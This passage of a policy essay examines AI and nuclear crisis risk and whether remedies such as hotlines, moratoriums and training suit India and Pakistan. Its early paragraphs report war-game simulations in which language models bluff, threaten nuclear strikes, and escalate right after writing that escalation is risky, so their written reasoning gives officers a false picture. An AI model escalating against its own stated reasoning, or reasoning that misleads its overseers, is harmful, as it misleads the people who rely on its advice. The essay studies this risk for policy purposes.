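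The results matter more if armed forces use language models to suggest courses of action. A model that recommends restraint in one test may recommend a nuclear strike when someone describes the crisis differently. Payne concludes that evaluators should test models with and without deadlines, which adds to the case for the testing standards Mishra wants. His results also bear on *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, in which Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how wars escalate. Payne thinks simulations can help with this only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Otherwise, planners might mistake the way GPT-5.2 escalates for the way a rival government would.

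Payne's games also partly test two claims in the September 2025 primer, where Mishra and Reiner forecast that AI agents would reason over long periods and cope well with limited information. The models did plan, bluff and remember past betrayals, over as many as 40 turns, but they coped less well with uncertainty. In one game, Claude was close to victory and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, just before GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

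The second claim is that a model's step-by-step written reasoning makes its thinking "more transparent and verifiable". Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of it, and much of it was perceptive. But in one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then escalated dramatically on the same turn. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. Neither passage would have shown an officer that the model was about to ignore its own sensible warning, and the warning might have made the officer trust the model more.

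## What would reduce the risk, and would it work in South Asia?

Most of the remedies in Mishra's work aim to give leaders more time, better information or a reliable way to reach the other side. Few would restrict AI directly. They were proposed mainly with the United States, Russia and China in mind, so India and Pakistan are a hard test of them. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025, when their official talks were already frozen.

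### The 2021 recommendations

Mishra is first author of the June 2021 ELN report, but its six recommendations come from a workshop. The first is regular talks on strategic stability between the United States and Russia and between the United States and China. Mishra and colleagues also recommend stronger talks among the P5, the five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises. A government that knows what a rival's routine exercises look like is less likely to mistake them for preparations to attack.

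The second recommendation is to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, since a person may doubt a warning that software would treat as real. Some participants wanted nuclear powers to keep AI out of these decisions altogether. The third is to bring new technologies under arms control, partly to keep them away from terrorists and criminals who could start a crisis. Participants doubted that the United States and Russia would accept limits on technologies that were still changing.

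The fourth recommendation, the most specific, is for governments to agree not to launch massive cyber attacks on each other's command systems, and to keep nuclear and conventional systems as separate as possible. Separation would have helped in the dazzled satellite case, because the attacker could have blinded the airbases' defences without affecting nuclear warning. The last two recommendations, better education about nuclear risks and more imagination about solutions, are goals rather than measures.

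The talks have gone badly since then. In 2021 participants were somewhat reassured by the five-year extension of New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons. The treaty has now expired, which has added to mistrust among nuclear-armed states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026).

An unsigned European Leadership Network report from December 2021 advises governments to make their intentions clear and keep "off-ramps", or ways to back down from a crisis. For example, a government that moves its missile launchers could announce that the move is defensive and say what would lead it to move them back. But the report also warns against assuming that everybody wants to reduce risks. A government that gains from frightening its rival has little reason to make its intentions clear.

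In the July 2025 interview, Mishra expresses her own concern about the lack of common testing standards, though she describes the gap more than she proposes ways to fill it. As a hypothetical example, if Washington and Beijing agreed to run their warning software on the same 1,000 recorded events, including civilian rocket launches, and to accept no more than one false alarm, each would know what the other meant by "tested".

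### A hotline for when everything else has failed

CATALINK, IST's most concrete proposal, is a design for a messaging system linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The idea predates Mishra's time at IST and appears in the Nautilus Institute's May 2020 study *Last Chance*. Her team now promotes it, and she co-wrote its main workshop report, *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023).

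Leaders would exchange cryptographic keys in person before any crisis. They would send messages using a simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would transmit each message over ordinary networks if they were working. If not, it would use a permanently active mesh network, in which many relays can pass a message along, so losing some doesn't cut the connection.

CATALINK's keys are meant to stop impostors. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the example of a Russian prankster who fooled Poland's then president on the phone by posing as the UN Secretary-General. With CATALINK, the president's device could have checked whether the message came from the right key. But confirming who sent a message doesn't show that it is true, so a leader who suspects a rival of lying will still be suspicious when using a secure line.

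In a joint text with IST, the European Leadership Network described CATALINK as past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. In March 2026 IST was still calling it a "blueprint". At an exercise in Geneva that February, players led four fictional nuclear powers through a crisis that began with damaged undersea cables. As more links failed, the players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. IST reports no second run in which they had CATALINK, so the exercise is evidence of the problem but gives little evidence that CATALINK would solve it.

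Some of the strongest doubts come from the May 2023 London workshop that Wehsener and Mishra summarise. Several participants thought hotlines lose their value once a government has decided on war. Some noted that certain governments may avoid open lines because they use risk to gain an advantage. Others were wary of multilateral lines, where signals could get confused. Some said that lines between military officers often work better than lines between politicians, because lives are immediately at stake. The participants still agreed that CATALINK could be a helpful addition to existing lines.

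### Training the people in the loop

The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator trains mid-career nuclear specialists in how AI systems work. An officer who has watched a model give a confident false answer may be more likely to ask for the raw data behind a warning. Sahil Shah leads the program, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026). Mishra publicly supported the launch as head of nuclear policy and later described how the institute's team designed the five-day session in July 2026.

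The program runs on a $400,000 grant. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025) justifies the grant on the grounds that nuclear experts in civil society and academia lack technical knowledge. But 20 of the 26 people in *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), work for the US government, its armed forces, or laboratories and research centres that it funds. The training therefore reaches people close to real decisions, but mostly on the US side of a crisis. None is listed under an Indian or Pakistani institution. IST gave preference to applicants from the United States, its allies and partner countries, and hopes to widen the intake. Applications for the 2027 cohort are open until 8 January, according to IST's *Call for Applications* (2026).

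### Moratoriums, pledges and what anyone could check

A stricter proposal came from ELN after Mishra had moved to IST. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) draws on confidential dialogues among experts from the five recognised nuclear powers. Saltini recommends that those governments quickly agree a moratorium on putting high-risk AI into nuclear command, with a scoring system to decide which models are high-risk. Large language models worry her most, because they can produce false information and nobody can fully trace their reasoning.

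Even with a promise of human control, a person may simply approve what an unreliable model recommends. The moratorium would avoid this by keeping the model out. But governments would have to agree on what counts as "high-risk", and the American order of June 2026 instead directs agencies to adopt advanced models without delay.

Presidents Biden and Xi took a more modest step on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement leaves both countries free to use AI in warning, targeting and advice, the uses that worry Mishra most.

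Neither government could verify the other's compliance with this statement. Inspectors would need access to some of the country's most secret computers, and the host could change the software after they left. They also couldn't tell whether an officer had weighed a recommendation or just clicked "approve". A moratorium would face the same problem. Common tests would help governments understand each other's claims, but wouldn't prove that a state was using the software it had tested. The victim of a cyber attack might find the intruder's code without knowing who put it there, or whether it was for spying or sabotage.

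Hotlines are much easier to check, because each side can send a test message every day. A promise to announce missile tests is also fairly easy to check, since radar or satellites may detect an unannounced launch. Promises about communication like these are the easiest to verify. Promises about what happens inside a command centre are the hardest, but they may still be worth making, because cautious officials can cite them in arguments at home.

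### Command in India and Pakistan

In the July 2025 primer, Saltini and colleagues describe two tiers in India's Nuclear Command Authority, a Political Council chaired by the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's prime minister also leads that country's National Command Authority, and Saltini and colleagues identify its Strategic Plans Division as the authority on nuclear matters in law and in practice.

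Saltini and her co-authors worry that both systems are centralised enough to have single points of failure. A leader who feared losing the only headquarters that could order a launch might launch early, or pre-delegate that power to field commanders. The primer spends only a couple of sentences on this concern and doesn't show how serious it is. Backup headquarters and communications would help more than CATALINK, which would not solve this problem because it connects leaders to each other rather than to their own forces.

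Although Mishra started out in South Asian security, little of her own writing on the region seems to concern AI. In a 2017 article for CSIS, she calls for India and the United States to work together to keep the Indian Ocean open and peaceful. She doesn't appear to have published her own commentary on the 2025 crisis. The closest she comes is her 2023 report with Wehsener on an imagined crisis between China, India and Pakistan. Participants hesitated to recommend force but broadly agreed on moving military capabilities into the region to show resolve, which a nervous rival could misread.

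### What happened in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan, and both sides then used missiles, drones and artillery. They agreed a ceasefire on 10 May over the hotline between their directors-general of military operations, after diplomacy by the United States and others.

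For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from India and Pakistan. She concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, which made them more willing to take risks with conventional weapons. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, however, warns that a future conflict would leave little margin for error. India's declared policy is not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan aims to deter threats at every level of conflict. An attack that India considers safely conventional might therefore look different to Pakistan.

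The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that the crisis also produced unprecedented levels of false information. Participants in the 2021 workshops had feared this, but the amount of false information doesn't prove that it misled either government's leaders.

The ceasefire is good evidence for hotlines but weaker evidence for CATALINK, because an ordinary line between two officers was enough once both governments wanted to stop fighting. They also had outside help in reaching that point. A better hotline could even encourage leaders to take risks if they came to believe they could always stop a fight in time.

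### What Indian and Pakistani experts fear

In July and August 2024 BASIC, a British think tank, asked experts to rate how 11 technologies would affect India and Pakistan's ability to prevent and manage crises, from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). BASIC's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (2025) reports that 44 of the 109 people invited took part: 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 others.

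AI for information warfare, such as deepfakes and propaganda, scored lowest on crisis prevention. Indian experts gave it 2.8, Pakistani experts 2.6 and the others 2.5. AI for command, communications and intelligence, the category closest to Mishra's recent work, got roughly neutral scores of 4.0, 4.0 and 3.8 from the same three groups. This suggests that these experts saw forged information as the more pressing danger. It doesn't show that AI in nuclear command is safe, because the category covers much more than nuclear systems.

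The survey also found signs of national bias. Indian respondents rated hypersonic cruise missiles 3.6 for crisis prevention, while Pakistani respondents rated them 2.3. India is ahead in developing these missiles. Each side thought the other was more advanced in AI for information warfare. The groups were small, and BASIC or its contacts already knew many of the respondents, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

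BASIC then brought Indians and Pakistanis together in Manama in November 2024 and in Istanbul in February 2025. The Istanbul participants agreed that removing humans from nuclear command would be dangerous. They discussed a pledge like the Biden-Xi statement, but some thought it politically impossible unless the P5 went first. They also recognised that such a pledge would leave the risks of AI advice in place.

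### Which remedies fit?

The most promising proposals build on agreements that India and Pakistan already keep. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, they exchange lists of those facilities every year, and had done so 34 times by 2025. Some participants in Istanbul wanted to extend the agreement to cover cyber attacks on nuclear command, much as the fourth ELN recommendation would. Others thought this would be exceptionally difficult in the current climate, and BASIC notes that leaders might not trust such a promise in a crisis. A smaller change, and one that would be easier to check, would be to add hypersonic cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement on announcing ballistic missile tests.

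Hotlines also fit the region. Participants in Istanbul suggested using the military hotline to discuss worries about AI, or creating a new one for cyber threats to nuclear systems. The London participants had earlier advised updating existing lines, including the one between the two foreign secretaries, before moving to something like CATALINK, and that still looks like the right order.

Khan (2026) argues in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that AI in conventional forces can raise the nuclear risk by itself. A pledge about launch decisions would not address this risk. If AI helps India track Pakistan's mobile missile units, for example, Pakistan may fear losing them and feel pressure to act first, even if humans control every nuclear weapon on both sides.

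Khan recommends such a pledge anyway, along with a dedicated channel for drone incidents and an informal understanding not to use cyber operations against systems close to nuclear command. She also wants "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences. If a system shot down one drone during an unclear alert, for instance, officers would need a second confirmation before letting it attack a wider set of targets. Khan's claim that her measures "do not require deep trust" is most convincing for pause-and-verify, which either country could adopt alone, though a pause could be dangerous if the attack were real. The understanding on cyber operations needs more trust than she suggests, because neither side could easily check that the other was keeping to it.

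The broader remedies fit South Asia less well. Regular stability talks would be useful, but the ELN report proposes them for the United States, Russia and China. India and Pakistan would first have to restart official dialogue. Saltini's moratorium is for the P5, so it would leave both countries out. Common testing standards would require them to discuss some of their most secret software. CATALINK includes every nuclear power, but leaders would have to exchange keys in person and agree on rules for a system that doesn't yet exist.

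China makes it harder for India and Pakistan to reach an agreement on their own. *Emerging Technologies and Southern Asian Nuclear Deterrence* (Akhtar and Sethi, 2024) examines why new technologies are driving an arms race among several pairs of nuclear rivals in the region. In Istanbul, Indian participants defended their country's missile defences and anti-satellite weapons as a response to China, while Pakistanis saw a growing imbalance with India. If India gave up such a system to reassure Pakistan, it would also be weaker against China. A drone hotline or a pause before firing would require much less of India, because it would not have to give up a weapon.
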